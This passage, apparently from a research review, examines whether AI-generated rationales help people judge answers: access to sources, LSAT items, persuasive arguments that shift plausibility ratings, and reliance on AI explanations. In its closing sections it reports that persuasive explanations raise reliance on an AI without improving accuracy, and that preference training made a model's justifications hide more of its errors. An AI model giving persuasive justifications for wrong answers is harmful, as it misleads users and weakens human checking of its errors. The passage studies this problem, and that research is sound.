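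This evidence for the value of sources is weaker than it looks. Every group could open the documents, so the experiment can't show how much worse people would have judged without them, and the participants' view of what was useful is another self-report. The setting also made checking unusually easy. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier question-answering study in which participants clicked on any of the linked sources only 22 to 28% of the time. Placing the relevant text beside the answer will probably help more than adding a link.

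Having a source to check against also helps explain the LSAT result. An LSAT question contains the whole argument, so a student who can't find the flaw alone can still check whether an explanation describes it correctly. Readers of the engineering problems had nothing comparable to check against. Pafla and colleagues used short passages, which made answers so easy to check that explanations could add little. Rationales seem most useful when a question is hard to solve but its explanation is easy to check, although no experiment has yet varied these two difficulties separately.

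### Persuasive rationales for wrong answers

A rationale can make a wrong answer look better even on everyday questions that need no expert knowledge. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025), people rated the plausibility of answers from CommonsenseQA and Social IQa on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). GPT-4o wrote one argument for each answer and one against it. The table gives the average ratings on CommonsenseQA.

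| Shown with the answer | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| Argument for it | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Argument against it | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| Both arguments | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

Arguments for an answer made wrong answers seem more plausible and right answers less plausible, almost halving the gap between their ratings. Palta and colleagues suggest that the surprising fall for right answers occurred because arguing for something obvious implies that it is open to doubt. On this evidence, a sentence about greasy food would make *indigestion* look more reasonable, while a sentence about a good time could make readers less sure of *have fun*. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with the same scale, so some of the change may reflect different participants, but this is unlikely to explain why the ratings for right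 and wrong answers moved in opposite directions.

Showing arguments for and against an answer also left a smaller gap than showing nothing, whereas on the engineering problems it gave the best results. The readers' own knowledge could explain this difference. Hearing both sides may help readers who have no idea whether an answer is right, but it can only lead readers away from a sound first impression.

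Rationales can also make people rely on an AI more without helping them judge when to rely on it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared explanations that varied in persuasiveness. People followed the AI's predictions more often when they had an explanation, but neither their average accuracy nor the match between their confidence and accuracy improved. The AI was right fairly often, so following it more should have improved accuracy, but it didn't because people became worse at choosing when to follow it. Persuasive explanations also made decision times longer and more variable.

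Training may make a model's justifications less useful for catching its errors. Zhu and colleagues tested Tulu 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, at successive stages of its training. They looked at grade-school mathematics problems where raters had accepted the model's wrong answer before seeing a justification. With the justification, raters caught 71.7% of these errors before the model was trained on preferences between responses, and 60.2% afterwards, although the model's own accuracy had risen substantially since the start of training. The raters were language models, so it is not yet known whether people would also miss more errors.

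With the same raters, rewriting justifications in a clearer or simpler style gave no consistent improvement. Having a stronger model check each factual claim and mark the doubtful ones raised the verifiability score by 0.03 to 0.09 for three models on two sets of factual questions. The stronger model's notes gave raters information that the original model did not have, as the retrieved paragraphs did for readers of the conservation articles.
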